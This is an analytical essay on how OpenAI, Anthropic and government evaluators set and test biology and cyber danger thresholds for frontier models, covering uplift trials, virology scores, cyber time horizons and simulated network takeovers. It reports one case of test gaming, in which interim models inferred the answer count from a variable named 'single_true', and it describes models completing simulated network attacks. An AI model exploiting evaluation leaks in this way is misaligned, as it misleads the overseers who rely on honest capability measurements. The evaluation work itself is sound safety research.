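The likelihood score measures how much probability the model gave in advance to the changes that later happened, and a lower score means more probability. If OpenAI averages natural logarithms, which is the usual method, Astra's score of 13.13 is equivalent to giving each change a probability of about 1 in 500,000, and the cut-off of 9.40 is equivalent to about 1 in 12,000. Astra would therefore have to give the right answers roughly forty times as much probability to reach the cut-off. This gap can't be compared with the one between 0.528 and 0.600, because the two scores have no common scale.

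OpenAI acknowledges that these cut-offs are difficult to set. For the three newer tests, it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. For the co-evolution test, it also used a statistical baseline based on patterns in earlier data. It based the packaging cut-off on guidance from internal and external experts. OpenAI calls all four cut-offs preliminary and expects to change its methods and thresholds as it learns more.

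Numerical estimates of AI risk, where they exist, often come from consulting experts, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Still, it would help to know how much the 14 experts disagreed. Their answers should be close together if they thought the danger began sharply at some level of skill. If one said 0.5 and another 0.95, the final 0.75 would look more like a compromise.

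Anthropic relies on expert opinion even more for its threshold on novel weapons. In *Review of the CB risk determination*, from September 2026, outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model had not reached that threshold. But they found that this verdict depended mostly on experts probing the model by hand, that there may have been fewer than ten of these experts, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

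### Where Anthropic's uplift ratios came from

Anthropic's best-known cut-offs come from trials in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and some with a Claude model as well. Before testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, Anthropic committed to treating an average score of 80% in the group using Claude as a sign of dangerous capability. It then added two ratios based on "further threat analysis", which suggested that a model would create significant additional risk if it multiplied people's performance by five or more in a real-world trial, and that the risk would remain acceptable at a multiple of 2.8 or less.

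Anthropic has not published that analysis. It withholds details of the attacks it worries about to avoid encouraging anyone to try them, as it explains in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). But the main assumption behind the ratios is public. Anthropic derived them for real-world attempts and then applied them to written plans, which it considered conservative because a real attacker also needs materials, hands-on skill and persistence.

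A written trial is conservative if models help more with planning than with the rest of the work. It would understate the danger if a model were better at rescuing failed experiments than at drafting plans. Plans also earn partial credit, so doubling someone's score may not double the chance that their plot works. Anthropic said it was unsure how uplift on a test translates into the real world and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

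In the Claude Opus 4 trial, people without the model scored 25% on average. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, pointed out that five times 25% is 125%. Anthropic did not state the maximum score, but if it was 100%, no model could have reached the upper cut-off. The earlier 80% target matches neither ratio, because it is 3.2 times 25%, which falls between the two.

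People with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, and people without it scored 25% ± 13%. Anthropic reported this as an uplift of 2.53 times, which is below 2.8, the level it had described as keeping risk acceptable. It still decided that the result was too close to rule the threshold out, and it was right to be careful. Each group had eight to ten people, and if the margins are standard deviations, the standard error on the ratio is about 0.5. If the people without the model had averaged 22%, the ratio would have been 2.86, above the 2.8 level.

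The score also depends on how the plans are marked. Anthropic first estimated the uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 2.1 times. That figure fell to 1.53 after Deloitte, the consultancy that marked the plans, updated its marking scheme.

### Why passing an easy test proves little

Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out and rule-in tests. A rule-out test checks for an ability that any dangerous model should have, so a model that fails it is probably not dangerous. A rule-in test is hard enough that passing it would be good evidence of danger, and it usually involves a trial with human volunteers. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, because rule-in tests are much slower and harder to run.

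Failing a rule-out test is reassuring, but passing one is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose evaluators think a model has a 20% chance of being over the threshold. A dangerous model would pass the test 95% of the time, and a harmless one would pass 60% of the time because the test is fairly easy. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to 3%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 28%. Ho and Berg make the same point about published biology tests, where a poor score is a good sign but a high score is "highly ambiguous".

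Anthropic had decided to treat a score below 50% on two long virology tasks as a rule-out and one above 80% as a rule-in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. It also beat the experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below the cut-off of 27. Given these mixed results, Anthropic switched on the stronger ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without having decided whether the model needed them, and said it might switch them off again if further tests showed that it didn't.

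Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified, and a developer that waited for proof could easily wait too long. But Anthropic activated the safeguards when its tests could no longer rule out the threshold, and that timing depends on how hard the tests are. With harder tests, Anthropic might have kept ruling it out for another model or two. The date a developer activates safeguards is therefore poor evidence that danger rose on that date.

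### Tests that saturate, change or leak

Developers call a test saturated either when models outscore experts or when scores have little room left to rise. Anthropic described the virology test on which experts averaged 22.1% as saturated because even its previous model had beaten them. Ho and Berg thought this was a mistake, since the best score by any model was then 43.8%, which left plenty of room for improvement. They were right that scores could still rise, as OpenAI measured Astra at 55.8% the following year. A test that models have passed can no longer rule out danger, but it can still show how quickly they are improving if developers keep running it.

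A truly saturated test can hide a jump in ability, because a good model and a far better one both score close to the test's ceiling. Replacing the test with a harder one can then make steady progress look like a jump. Successive models that all scored about 90% on the old test might go from 20% to 60% on the new one.

Replacement can also change a verdict. OpenAI believes that two of the three High biology tests on which Astra beat the cut-off may be saturated, and it is considering retiring both. Astra would then have passed one test out of two instead of three out of four, without having changed at all. (OpenAI also has evidence from outside testers and earlier laboratory trials, so it needn't change its mind.)

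A developer can guard against this by running the old and new tests side by side on several models. OpenAI did some of this in September, when it reported Astra's scores on two Critical biology tests it was retiring and Sol's scores on at least two of the three new ones. But Sol provides only one earlier data point, so developers will need results from a few more models before anyone can recognize a jump on the new tests.

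One of the retired tests accidentally revealed how many of its answers were correct. Its designers gave the model five candidate proteins, only one of which worked, and deliberately didn't tell it how many did. When OpenAI read the transcripts, it found that some interim versions of its models had worked out the number from a variable whose name included "single_true". A model that knows there is one right answer among five can score 20% by guessing, and the cut-off was only 30%. Astra scored 0%, against 7.6% for Sol, so the clue didn't push the finished model past the cut-off, though it might well have done so on a test with a lower one.

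The other retired test used AI models to judge designs for DNA sequences. OpenAI worried that as its own models improved, it would become harder to tell whether they were getting better at biology or just copying the judging models' mistakes. The company now prefers tests scored against laboratory results.

### Elicitation

A model's score also depends on how hard the testers try to bring out its ability. OpenAI says its results are a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts, longer runs or extra training could reveal more.

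The simplest example is the scoring of refusals, which determines whether Astra reaches the 80% cut-off on OpenAI's sixty questions about tacit knowledge (the kind people pick up by doing the work). Astra got 38 right, or 63%, and declined or sidestepped many of the others. OpenAI counts all of these refusals as correct, to be on the safe side, which raises the score to 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, leaves refused questions out of its calculations, and its method would give roughly 86% here.

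OpenAI's method can also produce a false jump, because a model trained to refuse more often collects more of these free marks and so looks more capable. OpenAI warns that some of Astra's reported scores rose very sharply, and attributes most of the rise to safety training. For the Critical tests, it also used a version of Astra without refusal training. This version did slightly worse than ordinary Astra on protein function (0.35 against 0.40) and slightly better on cell entry (0.45 against 0.42) and co-evolution (12.58 against 13.13). These small differences suggest that refusals didn't lower Astra's scores much on those tests.

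The number of attempts can matter even more. For the long virology tasks, Anthropic reported results over five attempts rather than one. If a model has a 40% chance of completing a task on each independent try, it has a 92% chance of completing it at least once in five. A score of 40% falls below Anthropic's 50% line, which would rule the threshold out, while 92% falls above its 80% line, which would rule it in. The 92% figure is the right one to use if an attacker can recognize a successful attempt and tolerate the failures, but otherwise it exaggerates the danger.

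Computing budgets raise a similar problem. In one design task used for Mythos 5.1, people had two to three hours, while the model could use one million tokens (the chunks of text it reads and writes), at a cost of about $50. *Review of the CB risk determination* estimates that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, and recommends that Anthropic show how the score changes as the budget grows. This would be useful for any test near a cut-off, because a score that is still rising when the budget runs out is weak evidence that the model would stay below the cut-off with a larger one.

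Finally, a score can go out of date after a model's release. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with tools that appear later. It suggests that developers leave a safety margin for this or put an expiry date on their results. The size of the margin is another judgment, and it changes the effective cut-off.

### Whether any cut-off marks an expected jump

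None of these developers has published evidence that harm rises sharply at one of its biology cut-offs. The expert percentiles are convenient reference points. Anthropic's two ratios, 2.8 and 5, refer to risk directly. Risk may grow over the range between them, or Anthropic may have been unsure where it grows. Under both readings, Anthropic was not predicting that risk would jump at either ratio.

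The closest thing to such a prediction is a cut-off that OpenAI has just retired. In the test with AI judges, the cut-off was a 90% win rate for the model's DNA designs against those of a free and fairly simple design program. OpenAI surveyed 20 experts about this cut-off, as it did for the 30% cut-off on the protein test, but it also explained why it chose a high number. Because anyone can use the program, OpenAI hypothesized that requiring the model to win nearly every time would be most likely to reveal a "qualitative capability shift".

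This is a fair argument for a high bar, since an expert gains little from a model that only matches a free program. It is less convincing as a reason to expect a shift at 90%, because a win rate depends on how consistent the competitors are as well as how good they are. If the program and the model both produced designs of very consistent quality, a tiny improvement could take the model's win rate from 10% to 90%. If the quality of their designs varied a lot, the model would have to improve much more to get there, and its win rate would rise gradually.

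OpenAI's hypothesis was also about capability, and linking it to harm would require a further argument. Astra won 11% of the time, slightly less than Sol, which was far too low to test the hypothesis. OpenAI cites expert guidance, its survey and a statistical baseline for the cut-offs on its current tests, and does not predict a shift at any of them.

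## Biology: measured uplift from one model generation to the next

Even if developers chose their thresholds by judgment, they could still happen to lie near a real jump in danger. Trials with human volunteers are the best evidence on this, because they measure what people manage to do with a model rather than how the model scores on its own. Researchers have run such trials in biology since 2024, but most have had few participants, and researchers have rarely given the same task to people using successive models.

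### Planning trials, 2024 and 2025

In the first trials, participants wrote plans. In early 2024 the think tank RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with a language model and the web and others with the web alone. The two sets of plans didn't differ significantly in quality. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published trials, reports a p-value of 0.64 for the RAND trial. If the models made no difference, a gap at least as large as RAND's would occur 64% of the time.

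OpenAI published a similar study of GPT-4 at about the same time, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's 2024 trial of Claude 3, with 30 experts, found no significant uplift either. None of these studies was large enough to rule out a moderate effect.

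By May 2025 Anthropic was measuring bigger effects. In its trial, participants had up to two days to write plans for acquiring a weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Anthropic measured an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day. The previous Sonnet model had reached 1.53 times.

Uplift therefore rose by 0.17 from one Sonnet to the next, but differed by 0.83 between two models released together. A plot of the older Sonnet followed by Opus 4 would show uplift rising by a whole point in three months, but most of that rise came from switching to a bigger model. Because the groups were small, some of it may also have been due to chance.

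A later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), reaches a much more worrying conclusion than RAND's 2024 trial. It uses examples of models' answers to argue that the models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. This doesn't directly contradict the trial, which tested older models. But examples of good guidance can't establish how many more people would succeed by following it.

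### The virology test and its plateau

The longest series of comparable scores comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions on which 36 virologists averaged 22.1%. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. OpenAI explains that a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones, so guessing rarely works.

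In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists tested on questions in their own specialties. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) cites this result as a reason for running laboratory trials. Scores for later models come from Anthropic, *Section 2* (a reader's summary of an Anthropic system card), and SecureBio's tests of GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Release | Score | Log-odds |
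|---|---|---|---|
| Average virologist | – | 22.1% | −1.26 |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | −0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 48.3% | −0.07 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57.4% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 50% | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 47% | −0.12 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 56% | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 57.8% | 0.31 |

The rise from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, 0.37 in log-odds in about two months, is the best candidate for a jump. This is uncertain because the table has only two earlier models and Opus 4.6 may not have been the best model available in February. Each score on the 322 questions that OpenAI uses also has a standard error of nearly three percentage points, and Anthropic reports the highest score from several versions of a model, which slightly inflates all of its results.

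Scores hardly changed within each line of models. The three Opus models scored between 47% and 50%, and the two Mythos models scored 56% and 57%. As with Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, the larger gain came from moving to a more capable line. Astra set SecureBio's record five months after Mythos Preview, with almost the same score.

Astra's other results from SecureBio were mixed. It scored lower than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test about human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%) and on a set of short-answer biology questions (61.6% against 67.6%). It did better on longer work. When SecureBio asked models to rebuild biological AI systems from published papers, Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which sets tasks that combine biology with programming, also found leading models at or above expert level. Recent progress has been clearer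 on tasks that a model carries out by itself than on exam questions, so tracking only exam scores would miss much of it.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

A model can outscore virologists on written tests and still be of little use to a novice in the laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States in which employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless test molecule. The five people with AI tended to do better than the five without it, but ten people are too few to support a conclusion.

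The research group Active Site ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, most of them undergraduates, to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI. No participant had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The AI group could use any leading model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

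The volunteers spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus, which represented the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

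Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On its own, this result is compatible with AI either cutting a novice's chances of completing all three by three-quarters or more than doubling them.

The interval is wide because very few participants finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

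Other measures favored the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also split the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

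The top of that interval is just below 2.8, the highest multiple at which Anthropic had considered the risk acceptable. Anthropic had switched on stronger safeguards for Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, a month before the trial began. If a typical task in this laboratory is a fair stand-in for an attack, Opus 4 was probably below the threshold for novices like these. It may not be, because an attacker has to finish every step, and small gains at each step can compound.

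### The same generation of models on paper

Written tests with many of the same models produced a much bigger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 novices work on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background did several written tests, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each.

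Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose from about 5% to about 17%, or roughly three and a half times. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, which is higher than the average virologist's score.

The cell-culture result from the laboratory trial, converted to the same scale, is an odds ratio of about 1.8. Cell culture was the laboratory task with the clearest benefit, but AI still helped far less there than on written tasks.

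Part of the reason is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as keeping a culture sterile or recognizing unhealthy cells. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because they could watch someone do the work.

Novices also have trouble recognizing bad advice. In the DNA-assembly task, models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, mistakes that an expert might have noticed. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the right ones at about the same rate. An error that loses one mark on a written test can waste days in a laboratory.

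Some of the gap may come from how people used the models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could interpret images. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in written tests, where models alone often outscored novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%. Yet in the laboratory trial, people who used AI more did no better at cell culture, so more practice might not have closed the gap.

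Uplift disappeared even in one written test. When Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key research paper for a long virology task, people without AI scored 58% and people with it scored 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that AI would have helped most with finding the right source, which providing the paper made unnecessary. The result is less clear than it looks, because they also accidentally left out some of the instructions and the models refused some requests. An attacker who already has good sources may gain less from a model than the headline figure suggests.

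The laboratory trial may overstate how much models would help real attackers, because its volunteers had a laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would need to obtain, and their models had no filters. It may also understate the help, because the volunteers had only eight weeks, and outside developers often take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. METR's review, written by a co-author of the trial, says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect.

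Researchers also disagree about whether novices are the right people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training may gain more, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that uplift to experts will come first and matters more for the worst risks. If so, the low success rates in the laboratory trial are reassuring about novices but provide little evidence about more dangerous potential attackers.

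### Trials with trained biologists

Anthropic has tested trained biologists on the same task with three successive models. No other published trial comes as close to measuring uplift by generation. The participants, who had doctorates, had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus that is difficult to work with but already described in the literature. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would guarantee failure.

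People using Claude Opus 4.5 made an average of 5.6 of these critical mistakes, compared with 6.6 for people using Opus 4.6 and 4.3 for people using Mythos Preview. Each group had ten or twelve people, and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its hours over four days instead of three. The apparent increase in mistakes from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 could easily be noise.

Mythos Preview looks like a large advance over Opus 4.6, with the log-odds of getting a critical point right rising from 0.55 to 1.16. Its gain over Opus 4.5 is only about 0.36. Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider fewer than 1.8 mistakes notable, which corresponds to log-odds above 2.20. Mythos Preview fell short of that cut-off by 1.04, which is more than its gain over either predecessor.

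The best protocol may be more important to watch than the average, since an attack would depend on the best one. The best protocols written with Mythos Preview and with Opus 4.6 each contained two critical mistakes, and neither would have worked as written.

Anthropic also asks specialists to probe each model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 3 is comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and 4 to a world-leading expert. The median for Mythos Preview in biology was 2. In September 2026, Anthropic reported the same median for Mythos 5.1, and biologists who had tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model the same or lower. No expert has yet given any model a 4. Because the scale has only five points, a model could improve a good deal without moving from 2 to 3.

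A different exercise, first run on Mythos 5 in June, produced what Anthropic called its strongest single sign of ability relevant to novel weapons. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to design a defense against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist outscored all three pairs with a specialist in plant disease. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

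The exercise is a sensible test of whether a model can replace a scarce specialist, but every pair used the model, so Anthropic can't tell how far apart generalists and specialists would have been on this task without it. The 72.5 days are also an estimate. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Mythos 5.1 and five pairs, the specialists did slightly better, though graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart. With so few pairs, one especially good biologist could account for the difference between June and September.

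The newest trial returned to novices and written plans. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares people using the company's Beam model with people using Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but acknowledged that the sample was small, that one result was an extreme outlier, and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Comparing two models also can't show that both are harmless, because they might help novices equally.

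### The decisions set beside the data

In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for Opus 4 but not for Sonnet 4, a model of the same generation. It was "unable to rule out" that Opus 4 had reached the known-weapons threshold. The two models' uplift ratios differed, but the difference reflects model size.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, also as a precaution, before the volunteers in the laboratory trial had finished. More than a year later, it said that further laboratory trials might change its precautionary rating of Astra. Astra did not score much higher than Sol on SecureBio's question-based tests, and OpenAI attributes the sharpest rises in its own test scores to refusals. Other developers have taken similar precautions. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic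 Scientists, cites a 2026 safety report which found that several companies had added restrictions because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make weapons.

Anthropic reached a firmer verdict on novel weapons, judging in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. It explained that it intended the threshold to signify "a major step-change in what threat actors become capable of", such as constant access to a world-leading expert. It conceded that under a very literal reading of the wording then in force, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help", because they make expert teams more productive.

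That concession explains the rewrite in May, for which the policy's changelog gave little reason. Anthropic's interpretation was sensible, since a threshold that any useful research assistant crosses would be worthless. But Anthropic used that interpretation to clear Mythos Preview and did not write it into the policy until the following month. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce expertise and leaves out other ways it could help.

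So far, nobody has observed a step-change in what attackers can do. The virology score rose noticeably with Mythos Preview, but the experts' judgments of its help didn't suggest that it had become a world-leading specialist. Those judgments also couldn't show that such a change will come suddenly. A model might replace specialists on one kind of problem after another, in which case the change would be gradual and Anthropic would have described only its start and end.

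In June, Anthropic again decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but it found the question much less clear than before and extended its restrictions to more areas of biology. It launched Fable 5, the version for general use, with almost all biology queries blocked, as it explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic was responding to a worrying new result, although none of the measures it had been tracking had jumped. The virology score had not risen since Mythos Preview, and the exercise with generalists and specialists had no earlier run for comparison.

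Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers all the company's models together, rated the risk from novel weapons as low. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company attached substantial uncertainty to this rating. In September Anthropic found only "modest capability gains" in Mythos 5.1 and again placed it below the threshold, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. The company still kept the broader restrictions.

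In August, Anthropic raised one risk rating, its estimate for known weapons, from very low to low after discovering that its biology filters had not been running on some traffic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap lasted eleven months and covered about 50,000 people who were giving feedback on the models. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse. The increase had little to do with capability, and the estimate had stayed at very low through more than a year of improving models.

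### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic explains these unsettled verdicts by saying that biology has entered a "zone of ambiguity", in which models pass the quick tests but passing proves little. When it introduced the term in February 2026, Anthropic said it had supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence. Anthropic found those results ambiguous too, partly because stronger models were available by the time such a study finished.

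The complaint about timing is fair. By METR's count, four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after the last session, when the newest models their volunteers had used were already out of date. A trial like this can provide evidence about the model a developer released last year, but the developer has to make decisions about its next one.

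The results were less ambiguous than Anthropic suggests. They made a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, at least for people with this much training and time, but left open whether AI helps novices a little or not at all. According to METR's review, the outcome surprised most of the experts and forecasters, and several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. The trial also measured how often novices succeed without AI, which researchers had disagreed about for years.

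Part of the ambiguity comes from the threshold's wording. No trial can settle whether a model can "significantly help" someone until Anthropic puts a number on the phrase. If Anthropic had set the line at three times the success rate on a typical laboratory task, for example, the pooled estimate would have put mid-2025 models below it. The number would be a convention, and people could reasonably argue for two or five instead, depending on how much risk they would accept. Once it was chosen, a trial could settle whether a model exceeded it.

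The ambiguity has also lasted a long time. In September 2026, sixteen months after the decision on Opus 4, Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the known-weapons threshold. The length of the ambiguity doesn't show whether the danger rises gradually or in a sharp jump. A gradual rise would prolong the ambiguity because the answer would not become obvious at any one moment, but a sharp jump would too if the available tests were too blunt to locate it.

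Repeated trials could directly measure the change in uplift between model generations. METR's review proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check what scores on quicker tests mean in practice. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading set of biology questions. Most of the trial's cost was fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. Finding people who can run a trial is harder, since the first took a team of four more than a year. To compare generations, the next trial could give one group last year's models and another group the newest, on the tasks that Hong and colleagues used. Several such trials would be enough to show whether one generation stood clearly above the trend.

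## Cyber: measured gains from one model generation to the next

Cyber tests are easier to repeat than biology trials, because a computer can check whether an attack worked and nobody has to recruit volunteers. Evaluators have therefore run the same cyber tests on many more models, which makes it easier to detect a sudden gain from one model generation to the next.

Models made a large early gain in capture-the-flag exercises, which require them to find a weakness in a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on the company's exercises in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. OpenAI warned at the time that some upcoming models might reach its High threshold.

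The rise from 27% to 76% in three months is a gain of about 2.1 in log-odds, but two scores can't establish a trend. The models were also different products, since the Codex line specializes in programming. The scoring widens the gap too, because OpenAI gives a model up to twelve attempts at each exercise, according to Epoch AI. The exercises vary in difficulty, but if they were all equally hard, a score of 27% would mean a 2.6% chance of success per attempt, and 76% would mean 11%. That would still be a fourfold improvement, though the model would fail most attempts. OpenAI has since retired the exercises because its models had saturated them, so the series can't be extended.

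### The trend in task length

The longest series of measurements goes back to 2019. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten professional security experts to estimate models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. By early 2026, the best models had a horizon of about three hours.

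The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a stricter measure, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in April, scored well above the faster trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a new trend.

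AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, at 16 minutes. Doubling every 4.7 months, that figure would have reached about 40 minutes by April 2026. AISI later put the leading models at roughly two hours under the same limits, so the break from the trend was roughly threefold, or about seven months of extra progress. The true break is probably smaller, because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best cyber model of its day and a line through the best models would start higher.

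AISI's measurements are also uncertain at the top of its scale. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI can tell that the model was well above trend, but not how well it would do on longer tasks.

The trend also depends on how much computing the testers allow. For these estimates, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which keeps old and new models comparable. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limit to 50 million tokens lengthened the leading models' horizon from about two hours to about 14. Newer models make better use of the extra tokens, so the trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. If a developer had set a danger threshold at eight hours, the same models would have passed it with 50 million tokens but fallen two doublings short with 2.5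 million.

### A simulated company network

AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack. In its simulation "The Last Ones", a model starts with a foothold in a corporate network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps to take over the network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. The results below come from four publications: AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, its post on task length, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and a joint test with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

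| Model | Date | Average steps, out of 32 | Full takeovers in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | April 2026 | – | 6 |
| Best US models tested | By July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 to 7 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |

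(The figure for Opus 4.5 is an inference. AISI says that an open model, GLM-5.2, got as far as Opus 4.5, and the joint test put GLM-5.2 at step 11.)

The average number of steps rose more gradually than the number of full takeovers, which appears to jump because no model had managed one before April 2026. Opus 4.6 got about five steps further than Opus 4.5, and the early version of Mythos Preview got six steps further than Opus 4.6, after a slightly shorter interval. The early version's result was close to what the trend from the two earlier models would predict, although a trend based on two models is weak evidence.

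The later version, which Anthropic gave to its partners, probably did break the trend. AISI didn't publish this version's average, but if it matched later models with similar takeover rates, the gain over Opus 4.6 was about 12 steps in two months. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts. Whether there was a jump therefore depends on which version is tested. Epoch AI gives this as one reason, along with saturated tests, why some people saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

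These networks are easier to attack than well-run real ones because they have no defenders and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested the effect of adding AI defenders to several simulated networks. Attackers' success fell from a range of 41–100% to 0–55%. The best attacker in those tests was Opus 4.6, so the results don't show how Mythos Preview or later models would do against a defended network.

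### What changed with Mythos Preview

An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then build an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it. The most dramatic gain Anthropic reported was in building exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. If both models had the same number of attempts, between 300 and 900, the gain was about 5 in log-odds.

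No capability measure for biology changed nearly as much. Still, Opus 4.6 could already build a few "crude" browser exploits, as Anthropic had warned earlier, though they worked only with some of the browser's protections removed.

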